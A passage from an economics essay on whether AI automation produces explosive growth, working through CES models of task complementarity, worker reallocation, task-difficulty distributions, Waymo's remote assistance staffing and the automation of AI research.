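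The blogger thinks that putting these dates into Jones and Tonetti's model would produce the faster growth. A rough calculation supports this. Once machines do everything, output is proportional to the amount of capital and to how productive it is. Suppose that happens in 2030, that machines then improve by 10 percent a year, as in the computer-like future, and that annual output starts at 40 percent of the value of capital. If a fifth of output goes into new capital and 5 percent of the old capital wears out each year, growth starts at about 13 percent and reaches about 27 percent by 2040, even without faster research. So the disagreement is about when machines can do the remaining work. Even complete automation would not make growth explode overnight, because the machines would still have to be built.

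The post is less convincing about σ. The blogger attributes the model's slow growth almost entirely to the low elasticity, but σ is 0.3 in both of the March futures, and growth explodes in one of them a century or more before it could in the other. The blogger also argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human, yet expects energy to limit growth after 2030. How much scarce energy limits output depends on how easily other inputs can replace it.

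Most of the gap between 13 and 30 percent comes from the prediction about robots, for which there is less evidence than for software. The measurements of how long a task AI can complete mainly cover computer work, and it is the blogger who extends them to nursing or wiring. Jones gives self-driving cars as a counterexample. Robot cars completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency, in 2005, but more than twenty years later people still do most of the driving.

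## Where freed workers go and how fast the last tasks are automated

Forecasts of 13 percent and 30 percent growth by 2040 differ mainly in when machines become able to do the remaining work, which complementarity doesn't determine. The timing of growth also depends on whether freed workers move to the tasks that still need people, and on how quickly machines take over those tasks. Two economies can therefore have the same tasks and the same elasticity of substitution (σ), yet one grows rapidly for years before full automation while the other hardly grows until then.

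A toy economy shows how much each of these matters. Its numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

### An economy of identical tasks

Suppose output depends on a large number of equally important tasks, which combine through the CES function with σ below 1. At first, people do all the tasks, the amount of each task is 1, and output is 1. Machines then take over a share β of the tasks and do them in unlimited amounts.

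The automated tasks then drop out of the CES function, as in Jones and Tonetti's calculation for unlimited software. If people do an amount x of each remaining task, output is x · (1/(1 − β))^(σ/(1 − σ)). If the freed workers stay idle, x remains 1. If they spread evenly over the remaining tasks, x rises to 1/(1 − β), because the same workforce now has fewer tasks to do.

Either way, output is

Y = (1/(1 − β))^p

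where p is σ/(1 − σ) if freed workers stay idle and 1/(1 − σ) if they all move. The idle version is Jones and Tonetti's formula, with β in place of the cost share. The version with reallocation uses the assumption of Aghion and colleagues that the whole workforce L concentrates on what is left, with L/(1 − β) workers per task.

| Share of tasks automated | σ near 0, idle | σ near 0, moved | σ = 0.3, idle | σ = 0.3, moved | σ = 0.5, idle | σ = 0.5, moved |
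|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 1.35 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 1 | 10 | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 | 7.2 | 720 | 100 | 10,000 |

The two exponents always differ by 1, so at 90 percent automation reallocation multiplies output by ten whatever σ is. Strong complementarity is therefore not enough to keep growth ordinary, because even when no task can replace another, an economy that automates 90 percent of its tasks becomes ten times richer if everyone finds work in the remaining 10 percent.

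Most of the gain can still come late, even if output grows a lot long before then. With σ at 0.3 and full reallocation, automating the first 90 percent of tasks increases output 27-fold, but that increase is less than 4 percent of the total gain from automating 99 percent.

Assuming unlimited machines exaggerates the gains from automating the last tasks. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) starts from a fixed stock of capital instead. If machines can do nine times as much work as the whole workforce and σ is 0.3, then with full reallocation, output is 2.7 when machines do half of the tasks, 9.5 when they do 85 percent, and 10 when they do 90 percent. Output then stops rising because every task already gets the same amount of work. Automating the last tenth of the tasks adds nothing until firms build more machines. Wages also fall, because people are no longer scarce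 and can earn only what a machine doing the same work would earn.

### Who can do the remaining work

Output can rise substantially even if only some freed workers move to the remaining tasks. With σ at 0.3, unlimited machines and 90 percent automation, output is 2.7 if all freed workers stay idle, about 5 if a tenth of them move, and about 15 if half do. If those who move are half as productive as the workers already there, they have the same effect as half as many fully productive workers.

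It matters more whether newcomers can enter all of the remaining tasks. Suppose half of those tasks are closed to them, perhaps because the work needs a licence or ten years of practice, and every freed worker moves into the other half. Output is then 3.6, compared with 27 if all the tasks were open. This loss would not show up in the unemployment rate, because everyone still has a job.

People in the closed trades would earn about 72 times the original wage, and everyone else would earn less than 0.5% of it. Korinek and Suh describe a similar split when workers differ in how easily machines can replace them, with wages rising for a shrinking group of superstars while automation devalues most of the workforce.

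To predict which tasks will be left, Jones and Tonetti rely on Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as advanced mathematics, is often easy for machines, while walking, seeing and handling objects are hard for them. If the remaining tasks come naturally to people, many freed workers should be able to do them. But the paper's examples of work that people may keep for decades differ in how easily freed workers could take them up. An accountant could probably learn to sit with a confused dementia patient through the night, but rewiring a renovated building takes years of training, and hardly anyone can become a professional athlete.

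In the toy economy, high wages should draw freed workers into the remaining tasks. When all of those tasks are open and σ is 0.3, each person still working at 90 percent automation earns 27 times the original wage, whether or not the others have found work. Employers would have good reason to pay for almost any amount of training. If people stay idle anyway, it is probably because they can't learn the work, the law keeps them out, or the work won't last long enough to repay the training. Outside the model, wages may give people less reason to move. If machines are still scarce, or too many people crowd into care work, a former accountant might earn less in a care job than in accounting.

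Past automation is encouraging evidence that freed workers can move to other tasks, but it was not a severe test. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. If workers were spread evenly over those tasks, about one in sixty had to change tasks each year. Careers last around forty years, so about one worker in forty retires each year, and a young worker can start on a different task. The economy could therefore have made most of the adjustment without retraining anyone in mid-career.

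### Growth while the tasks run out

The table of outputs contains no dates. With full reallocation, the economy is 27 times richer at 90 percent automation, but reaching that level could take ten years or a century, and growth can speed up or slow down along the way.

If machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year, output grows at a steady rate of roughly p times that percentage. With full reallocation of freed workers and σ at 0.3, p is 1.43, so automating 2 percent of the remaining tasks a year makes output grow by about 2.9 percent a year. If the freed workers stay idle, it grows by 0.9 percent. Aghion and colleagues simulate this path and get steady growth even as the share of tasks done by people falls toward zero.

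If machines take over the same number of tasks each year, the human share falls in a straight line to zero. Growth equals p divided by the number of years left, so it rises without limit as that number approaches zero. The next table shows a 20-year transition from no automation to full automation.

| Years left | Share of tasks people still do | Growth over the next year, σ = 0.3, idle | σ near 0, moved | σ = 0.3, moved |
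|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 2.2% | 5.3% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 50% | 4.6% | 11% | 16% |
| 5 | 25% | 10% | 25% | 38% |
| 3 | 15% | 19% | 50% | 79% |
| 2 | 10% | 35% | 100% | 169% |

Growth is unusually fast from the first year if freed workers move to other tasks. If they stay idle instead, growth starts at an ordinary rate and is still below 5 percent halfway through.

Erdil and Besiroglu respond to the view that slow automation will prevent explosive growth with a simulation in which AI automates 1 percent of the original tasks every year, and full automation eventually makes output a hundred times larger. Growth is slow at first and extremely fast towards the end, and a lower σ makes this contrast sharper. In the toy economy with a p of 1.43, automating all tasks evenly over a hundred years produces growth of 1.4 percent a year at the start, about 3 percent halfway through, and more than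 their 30 percent threshold for explosive growth only in the last six years. Slow automation can therefore end in explosive growth, provided that it continues at the same speed until every task is automated.

The human share may not reach zero by a fixed date. *Data-Driven Automation* predicts a long tail, in which the share might shrink as 1/t. Growth would then be p divided by the years that have passed, rather than by the years left. It would be fastest early on, falling from around 14 percent in year 10 to 1.4 percent in year 100.

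The historical estimates best fit a pattern in which machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year. In American private business, that percentage was 1.6 a year from 1950 to 1975, 1.9 from 1975 to 2000, and 1.7 from 2000 to 2023. Measured as a share of all tasks, automation slowed from 0.9 percentage points a year to 0.4. If the share of tasks left to people fell in a straight line to zero, it would break with this pattern, because machines would have to take over a growing percentage of the remaining tasks each year.

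### Which doubling comes first

Christiano's output-doubling criterion requires world output to double over some four-year period before the first one-year doubling begins. For the straight line, the condition for meeting it is easy to derive.

1. With u years left, output is proportional to u^(−p). Over the next n years it therefore grows by a factor of (u/(u − n))^p.
2. That factor is 2 when u/(u − n) equals 2^(1/p). Call this number r.
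3. A doubling that takes n years thus begins with nr/(r − 1) years left and finishes with n/(r − 1) years left.
4. The four-year doubling finishes with 4/(r − 1) years left, and the one-year doubling begins with r/(r − 1) years left.
5. The four-year doubling is complete in time if r is at most 4, which means that p is at least 1/2.

With full reallocation, p is always at least 1, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's standard however strongly the tasks complement each other. If the freed workers stay idle, p reaches 1/2 only if σ is at least 1/3. Jones and Tonetti used a value of 0.3 in March, which is just below that. At 0.3, the one-year doubling begins 15 months before the end, and the four-year doubling finishes 12 months before it.

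The sweep must also be long enough to include the four-year doubling, which begins eight years before the end if p is 1 and a little over ten years before the end if p is 1.43. In a shorter sweep, output more than doubles in the first four years, and a generous judge might count that as the four-year doubling. But if p is 1, a sweep of less than four years fails even if the four-year period is allowed to include years of flat output before the sweep began.

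Growth accelerates only if machines take over a rising percentage of the remaining tasks each year. With full reallocation and σ at 0.3, output doubles in four years if machines take over about 11 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and in one year if they take over 38 percent. Whether a four-year doubling finishes before a one-year doubling starts depends on how quickly growth accelerates. Suppose the growth rate is multiplied by m each year. Growth over the past four years then adds up to (1 − m⁻⁴)/ln m times the current rate, and growth over the coming year to (m − 1)/ln m times. The two are equal when m is about 1.93, which means the growth rate doubles in a little over a year. If it doubles more slowly than that, the four-year doubling comes first.

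In this case, σ and reallocation affect how soon growth becomes that fast, but not the order. Growth can also accelerate before the economy automates its last task. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly concludes that hard-to-automate tasks in AI research need not prevent an acceleration if automation advances quickly enough.

### What sets the pace

The pace depends partly on how much harder the last tasks are than the first. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that the computing requirement of the hardest task machines can do grows by a constant percentage each year. If there is a hardest task overall, machines reach it on a definite date. If the difficulties follow a Pareto distribution, a common shape for quantities with a few extremely large values, there is no hardest task, and machines take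 over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year. The straight line results if tasks are spread evenly over the orders of magnitude up to a maximum.

In the simulations, growth is about ten times as fast when all tasks are automated within five or twenty years as when task difficulty follows a Pareto distribution, the case that resembles the past century. The difference comes from the distribution of task difficulty, which nobody can observe directly for tasks that machines can't yet do.

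Erdil and Besiroglu consider wide variation in how hard tasks are to automate one of the better reasons to doubt explosive growth. A 10,000-fold increase in output over 80 years, for example, would mean growth of about 12 percent a year, far below their threshold for explosive growth. But the largest plausible gap they know of between AI that noticeably affects the economy and AI that can do everything is about ten orders of magnitude of training computation. They expected better hardware and algorithms to close even that gap in at most 30 to 40 years.

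One way to estimate the pace is to measure the length of the tasks AI can complete. METR, which evaluates AI systems, calculates a "time horizon" for each AI. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the AI completes in half of its attempts. In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (Windows on Theory, 2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak assumes that this horizon doubles every six months and that the share of tasks longer than T hours is proportional to 1/T. Each doubling then halves the share of tasks left to people, so automation would go from half of an industry's tasks to 97 percent in four doublings, or two years.

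Barak calls the assumption about task lengths very rough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates the distribution from 96 tasks that METR uses and finds that long tasks are somewhat rarer than Barak assumed. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining work, and the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Together these figures imply that AI becomes able to do 92 percent of the remaining work each year, or between 63 and 97 percent across Tadepalli's range for the distribution. The historical rate was about 2 percent a year.

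This comparison is weak outside software and research, where the 96 tasks come from, so it says little about nursing or plumbing. Tadepalli applies the tasks only to AI research. The comparison also sets the time horizon, which measures what AI can do, against a historical rate that measures what firms have automated.

Most employers would find a 50 percent success rate far too low, but requiring a higher one may not delay automation by much. According to Barak, GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50 percent reliability and only 26 minutes at 80 percent. Both horizons have grown at about the same rate, so requiring 80 percent reliability delays automation by a little over a year if horizons double every six months. Barak suspects that the messiness of real work has a similar effect, dividing the horizon by a roughly constant number. If so, messiness postpones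 automation without slowing it down. But if long tasks are disproportionately messy, the last tasks will take much longer to automate.

### Whether one system can learn every job

The best reason to expect the last tasks to be automated faster than in the past is that AI is general. Engineers had to mechanise farming and office work separately because the two needed different machines. Programmers, lawyers and accountants can all use the same language model, and an improvement to it may help with all their tasks at once. Barak points out that the best models for software engineering learn from very general data and are often good at many other things.

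*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested how broad this progress is, using more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks from American occupations. It found that AI improved steadily across many kinds of task, like a rising tide, with little evidence of "crashing waves", in which AI abruptly masters a few kinds of task at a time. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If the trends persist, AI will complete most such text-based tasks with 88 to 97 percent success by 2030, at a quality that is just good enough.

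Many tasks could be automated at about the same time even if AI improves steadily, so this evidence doesn't establish that automation will be gradual. Suppose employers hand over a task when AI succeeds 95 percent of the time. If a thousand tasks improve together, they may all pass that threshold within a year or two, after a long period in which none did. The share of tasks automated would then rise suddenly. The study also covers only tasks that a language model can at least attempt, so it provides little evidence about manual tasks.

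*Data-Driven Automation* models generality by letting data from one task improve machines' performance on others. If every task can help every other, directly or through a chain of other tasks, the economy eventually automates completely. But data from a core of similar tasks may help much more with tasks inside the core than with those outside it. In that case, machines take over the core quickly while people still do most of the work elsewhere.

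Generality is most in doubt in robotics. Barak sees no fundamental reason why the tasks robots can do should grow in complexity much more slowly than those of other AI systems, but knows of no data either way. Even excellent robot software would need robots to run on, and a robot costs more to make than a copy of a program. The cost of running AI at a given level of ability has fallen at least tenfold a year, and no one expects motors and steel to get cheaper that fast.

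If physical work is automated much more slowly than office work, the economy could boom and then slow down well before all tasks are automated. Suppose two thirds of all tasks are office tasks, and machines take over 75 percent of the remaining ones each year, as Barak's halving time implies. The other third are physical tasks, and machines take over 2 percent of the remaining ones each year. After three years people still do 32 percent of all tasks, nearly all of them physical. With σ at 0.3, output has risen fivefold if every freed office worker has moved to the remaining tasks, and by 62 percent if none has. Growth then soon falls to 2.9 percent a year with reallocation and 0.9 percent without. Korinek and Suh simulate a similar burst followed by a long tail. In their simulation, wages collapse and recover only once the economy has built enough capital to make labour scarce again.

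### Retraining for work that may not last

The fivefold rise is hard to believe, because two thirds of the workforce would have to learn physical trades within about three years. The largest growth figures in the toy economy require both fast automation and reallocation, which rarely occur together because fast automation makes reallocation harder. The next table keeps σ at 0.3 and shows the prospects of a worker who starts a two-year course to learn one of the remaining tasks.

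| Remaining tasks automated each year | Growth, idle | Growth, moved | Chance that the task still needs people after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.9% | 2.9% | 96% |
| 9% | 4.1% | 14% | 83% |
| 38% | 23% | 98% | 38% |
| 75% | 81% | 625% | 6% |

At 2 percent, the course is a safe investment. At 9 percent, which Barak suggests may be more realistic than 75 percent in a calculation about research tasks, the course is still probably worth taking, but retirements no longer free enough people to fill the gap, and many workers would have to retrain in mid-career. At 75 percent, it makes sense only for work that people can learn in weeks or have special reason to think will be automated last. Growth would then be closer to the idle column, though 81 percent a year is still far above normal.

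Growth therefore stays ordinary for longest when automation is moderately fast and freed workers can't enter the trades that still need people. Those trades would also be the most rewarding to automate. With wages at 72 times their old level, firms would pay enormous sums for a machine that could do the work, and AI developers would try to build one. A general AI system might master a trade that takes ten years of practice sooner than a retrained accountant could, but a licensing law would probably keep both out.

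## Whether the last human tasks are essential

A trade that machines can't do and newcomers can't enter holds back the economy only if buyers can't manage without it. In the solar firm, the roofer is a bottleneck as long as customers want panels on their own roofs. Suppose roofers charge $300 a house, and a company could instead have machines mount the same panels in a field for $2,000 a house, including land and cables. At first, everyone chooses the roof. But if roofers become scarce enough to ask for $5,000, customers will buy their electricity from the field, and the shortage of roofers will no longer limit how much solar power people get.

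In a CES production function with σ below 1, output is zero if any task is left undone, so firms have to keep paying for each task however expensive it becomes.

Bayesian Investor objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks. Jones and Tonetti do assume this, but they define a task by its purpose. "Till the soil" is one task, and manual labour, an ox with a plough and a GPS-guided tractor are three procedures for it. A new procedure that needs no people counts as automating the task. By this definition, the field of panels is another procedure for supplying a house with electricity, so it doesn't skip a task.

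The definition makes it easier to believe that every task is essential, since people will go on needing electricity, but harder to believe that any task must stay human, because nobody can list the procedures that engineers haven't invented yet. Elevator operators, for example, seemed essential only if the task was defined as operating an elevator rather than moving people between floors.

### What the estimates of σ measure

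Jones and Tonetti base their σ on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. They cite a meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues, which combines the results of earlier studies and has a mean estimate of 0.3. Oberfield and Raval found values between 0.5 and 0.7, and Young found about 0.4 to 0.5.

These figures are an upper bound on substitution between tasks. Suppose wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 5 percent more capital per worker. The elasticity between capital and labour is then 0.5. Part of the response comes from firms doing relatively more of the tasks that machines already do, and σ measures only this part. The rest comes from giving machines tasks that people used to do. If newly automated tasks account for 2 of the 5 percentage points, σ is 0.3.

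The bound still leaves a wide range for σ. Taken literally, the meta-analysis puts σ below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti used in March, while Oberfield and Raval's highest estimate would allow 0.7. The gain from unlimited cognitive work would be 19 percent at a σ of 0.3 and about 160 percent at 0.7.

A more serious problem is that the studies cover modest price changes, whereas the forecasts concern enormous ones. If the field becomes worthwhile only at $2,000, a researcher who saw roofers' charges vary between $300 and $400 would wrongly conclude that customers never replace roofers. The CES function makes the convenient assumption that σ is the same at every price, but the studies provide no evidence for this so far outside their price range.

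AI may also differ from older kinds of capital. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the elasticity between labour and AI as a result of firms' decisions instead of a fixed number. Training an AI for a task costs the same however often a firm uses it, so AI's advantage is greatest in tasks that firms do on a large scale. Suppose a person inspects a part for 10 cents, an AI does it for 1 cent, and training the AI costs $90,000. A factory must inspect a million parts to break even. If training costs fall to $9,000, it needs to inspect only 100,000. How strongly firms respond to cheaper AI depends on how many of them are close to breaking even, and that number changes as prices fall.

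Few studies directly estimate the elasticity of substitution for AI. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models developing economies, found no estimates for Latin America and tried values from 0.8 to 1.6 for the elasticity between AI and workers. AI complements workers at the bottom of that range and replaces them at the top. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) estimates the elasticity between tasks at 1.17, but with a standard error of 1.64. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from below zero to about 4.4, so the estimate is consistent with almost any view of how AI will affect growth.

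### Computers' falling share of income

Jones and Tonetti have a second piece of evidence for a low σ. In the late 1990s, the share of American business income that went to computers rose from around 3.7 to 4.3 percent. Since 2000 it has fallen to 3.0 percent, even though firms use vastly more computing power. The Baumol effect predicts this decline. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have devoted a larger share of their spending to it as its price fell.

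The size of the fall is harder to interpret. In the CES function, the ratio of spending on computers to spending on everything else changes with their relative price raised to the power 1 − σ. Suppose, cautiously, that computing has become only ten times cheaper since 2000. If σ were 0.3 and computers still did the same tasks as in 2000, their share would have dropped to about 0.9 percent. The actual share is more than three times that, so either computers have taken over many new tasks or σ is much higher than 0.3. With no new tasks, σ would have to be about 0.84 to fit the figures.

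Computers have taken over new tasks, so σ could still be 0.3, but the income share can't establish that. The share's rise in the late 1990s shows that new uses can outweigh falling prices for years.

The figures are good evidence that computing power wasn't the scarce input, but they don't show what was. It may have been tasks that only people could do, or it could equally have been land, energy or planning permission. The figures also come from statistics published in 2024, too early to include much of the recent spending on AI.

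### Bottleneck work and accessory work

Economic growth may not depend on every task that people still do. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) imagines a world where AI can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power, and divides that work into two kinds.

Work is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit. Likely examples are energy production, logistics, science and national defence. All other work is supplementary, or "accessory" in a July 2025 draft by Restrepo. Output can keep growing while the amount of supplementary work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps the work of academic economists as examples.

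In Restrepo's model, machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. If people kept one such task to themselves while machines expanded everything else, each extra unit of that task would become more and more valuable, but the cost of the computing power needed to replace it would stay limited. The task would eventually be worth automating. Only accessory work can stay entirely human, because its value never rises that far. Once machines take part in all bottleneck work, output grows at the same rate as computing power.

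This can take a long time even after machines are able to do everything. Suppose each house needs one unit of planning and one of building, and ten people can each do one unit of either in a year. Machines need 1 unit of computing power to plan a house and 100 to build one. Restrepo lets computing power include the energy that machines need for physical work. The people are most useful as builders, because together they save 1,000 units of computing power. If machines can also build, the number of houses built in a year is the available computing power plus 1,000, divided by 101.

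| Computing power | Houses a year if only people can build | Houses a year if machines can build too |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 109 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 1,000 |

If machines can build from the start, the first hundredfold increase in computing power only doubles the number of houses, because the machines are adding to the work of ten capable people. The next hundredfold increase multiplies the number by fifty, but output never jumps. But if computing power has already reached 100,000 when machines learn to build, output rises from 10 houses to 1,000 as soon as they start.

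Restrepo draws a similar contrast for wages, which change smoothly when computing power is scarce and abruptly when the constraint is a missing algorithm. A sudden late gain therefore requires plenty of spare capacity before machines can do the last essential task. Data centres built for office work might provide the computing power, but physical tasks would still require building robots.

Restrepo's two categories are less helpful for predicting growth than they first appear. By the definition, a task is also a bottleneck if its price rises without limit as output keeps growing. In the CES function, this happens to any task whose amount stays fixed, even when σ is above 1 and the economy can grow without more of it. If people will pay ever more for a live concert as they get richer, concerts are a bottleneck in this sense, even though other production doesn't depend on them. Restrepo accepts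 that the boundary between the categories depends on future preferences.

The result that growth follows computing power also depends on the assumption that computing power grows at a rate set outside the model. Even when AI does scientific research, growth in the model is faster but does not explode. If an economy spent its extra output on more computers, the growth of computing power might itself speed up.

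### If machines can't do the physical work

Restrepo assumes that machines can do physical work, and that enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human touch. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, drops the first assumption. Some physical bottlenecks may need vastly more computing power than mental work does, or be impossible to automate.

In Bara's numerical example, mental and physical work are equally important, but machines need ten million times as much computing power to do an hour of physical work as an hour of mental work. If computing power grows by 22 percent a year, machines can do all the mental work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after about 92.

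The dates mean little because the example compares an estimate of the whole world's AI computing capacity with only half a million full-time workers. It also treats that capacity as 10²² operations a year, although Bara's introduction gives it as 10²² per second. The gap between the two dates is more reliable, because it depends only on the ten-million-fold difference and on how fast computing power grows. The gap is 81 years if computing power grows 22 percent a year, and 23 years if it doubles every year.

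Even physical work that machines can never do wouldn't stop growth in Bara's model. Workers would keep half of all income forever, but output would still grow by about 10 percent a year with no increase in the number of workers or their productivity, because Bara sets σ between mental and physical work at 1. With σ below 1, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people get better at physical work, as it does when Jones and Tonetti let people keep a small share of tasks forever. Bara's objection to Restrepo therefore supports the case for slow growth only if σ is also below 1.

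In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate how long physical work will still need people. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks that within ten years AI will more likely than not be able to maintain and expand itself without people. Lee, a journalist, puts the chance of this happening within twenty years at less than 10 percent. Cotra suspects that the main weakness of today's humanoid robots is the AI controlling them, which AI companies are improving quickly. Lee points to the robots' clumsy hands, short battery life and frequent repairs, and notes that sidewalk delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago but still haven't.

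Lee also explains why people may keep a task that machines could do. A simple robot can often do 90 percent of a job if someone puts a box of parts next to it, and this arrangement costs less than a humanoid that can fetch its own parts. The person carrying the boxes isn't much of a bottleneck, because the firm would buy the humanoid if such workers became scarce, just as the solar customers would turn to the field.

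Lee says a robot might do 99 percent of the work in a remote Chilean mine, but somebody still has to be there for the remaining 1 percent. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough to keep a mostly automated civilisation running, whereas Lee thinks it would take far more because the work is so spread out. They disagree partly about how many machines one person can look after.

### Looms and driverless taxis

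Weavers stayed essential while machines did more of the work. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) cites the economist James Bessen's finding that weavers kept working in large numbers after power looms arrived. Their work shifted towards fixing mechanical problems and coordinating several looms.

Suppose a loom needs a weaver's attention for 12 minutes in every hour, so one weaver can tend about five looms. If a better loom needs only 6 minutes, the weaver can tend ten, and at 3 minutes, twenty. Each improvement immediately raises the amount of cloth produced per weaver, even though no loom can run without one.

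A weaver can leave a loom unattended because, if a thread breaks, the loom stands still and the mill loses only a little cloth. A car in traffic that needs a driver can't wait, so for years each self-driving taxi carried a safety driver, whose presence cancelled the saving from automation. Lee recalls that the software of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, handled 99 percent of cases ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long the rest would take. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" still needs constant human supervision, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), so it may make driving easier but doesn't free the driver to do other work.

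Waymo has removed the driver but still uses people to assist its cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February the company had 3,000 cars providing more than 400,000 rides a week, with about 70 remote staff on duty at any time. The staff don't watch the cars continuously. They give advice when a car's software requests it in an uncertain situation, and the software can reject that advice.

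All seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to reveal how often remote staff step in, but Waymo's figures set a limit. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, which is less than 1.8 minutes per ride. Waymo's cars drive about ten miles for each ride, including the miles without a passenger. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that would take a human driver half an hour. So even if the remote staff were never idle, they would spend at most 6 percent of the time that a driver would. (Cleaning, charging and repairs also take labour, which these figures leave out.)

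Once nobody has to sit in the car, the remaining work can also move to wherever labour is cheaper. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of the remote staff are in the Philippines. Regulators could reverse some of the saving. Markey's office wants federal standards, and describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after bad advice from a remote worker. A rule requiring one remote worker for every four cars would multiply the staff by about ten.

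The saving comes suddenly in a single taxi but gradually across the economy, because each car has to be built. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). At February's number of rides per car, that fleet would provide 2.7 million rides a week. If each ride saved half an hour of a driver's time at $20 an hour, the fleet would save about $1.4 billion a year, less than a hundredth of a percent of American output. Waymo could also use its cars better. It completed a record 1.5 million rides in California in September, but nearly half of the miles it drives there carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). An empty mile costs less without a driver to pay, and the car is increasingly the scarce resource.

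In both weaving and taxis, the gains came when one person could look after many machines, even if the human task remained. Weavers could divide their attention almost from the start, so output per weaver rose early. Taxi companies had to wait until a car could handle every emergency by itself, or at least pull over and ask for help. The same condition applies to the tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep. An electrician might supervise several robots rewiring the same building, since a robot can stop until someone has checked a cable. But a confused patient with dementia can't be left waiting at night, so a machine that does most of the caring may not free any caregivers until it can be trusted alone.

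## Whether AI research is automated before the rest of the economy

AI research involves few of the tasks, such as caring for dementia patients, that may keep people in work elsewhere for decades. Machines could therefore take over the last human tasks in AI research before they do so in the rest of the economy. AI might then improve much faster while most firms carried on as before.

Automating AI research would barely change the growth figures at first. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025; not the Charles Jones who works with Tonetti) puts all research and development at roughly 3 percent of the economy, and AI research is only part of that. If machines did all research and development at no cost, and every researcher found an equally productive job elsewhere, output would see a one-time rise of about 3 percent. The large gains would come when other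 industries used the better AI.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to expect AI research to be automated first. The work is mostly digital, and success is often easy to measure. Automating it would give an AI company a big advantage over its rivals, and the company already has data on how its own staff work. If chips are scarce, the company may also prefer to use its best system for its own research instead of renting it to customers. That would weaken Christiano's profit argument, because a valuable system could exist for months without earning anything that shows up in economic output.

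### From 20 percent of tasks to all of them

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, defines takeoff as the period between when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and when it could readily automate 100 percent. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. The length of takeoff depends on how much effective compute must grow between those two points and how fast it grows. Davidson's best guess was that it must grow by a factor of 10,000, but he thought anything from 10 to 100 million was plausible.

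Without any help from AI, a ten-thousandfold increase in effective compute takes eight years at growth of about threefold a year. A more careful simulation of human investment gives twelve years, and letting AI do a growing share of hardware and software research cuts that to five. When Davidson varies the assumptions, the median falls to about four years, and then to three once he allows for AI research being easier to automate than other work. In this model, AI helping with research at all matters much more than research being automated before the rest of the economy. The results vary widely, with a tenth of the simulations taking less than ten months and another tenth more than twelve years.

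The median for research tasks alone is 4.3 years. It is this long, even though research is easier to automate, because the period is measured from an earlier date. By the time AI can do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks, it may already do most of those in AI research.

All of these figures concern what AI could do. Davidson estimated that AI at the 20 percent mark could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if firms used it wherever it was profitable, but he ignored delays in deployment. With such delays, growth could look ordinary until the end of the period he forecast, even if his forecast was exactly right.

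Forecasts have moved much earlier since 2023. Davidson's median year for AI that can do all cognitive tasks was 2043. Chan and colleagues extrapolate more recent trends and tentatively expect that by mid-2028, AI will complete AI research projects that last months.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish "narrow" AI abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. In their model, AI research can accelerate while output doesn't, because better AI can improve algorithms, and better algorithms can improve AI, without involving the wider economy.

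### Bottlenecks inside the laboratory

Research also involves complementary tasks: choosing a question, designing an experiment, running it and interpreting the result. A laboratory that does three of these very well still has to do the fourth.

Benjamin Jones models this with the CES function and a fixed research budget. Let s be the share of today's spending that goes to tasks which AI and other machines will do without limit. Research then speeds up by a factor of

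(1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ))

This is the formula for the toy economy in which all freed workers find new tasks. It applies here because a laboratory can move its money to whatever is still scarce. In Jones's main example, a third of the budget goes to equipment and materials, two thirds goes to people, and σ is 0.5. The other columns apply his formula to lower values of σ.

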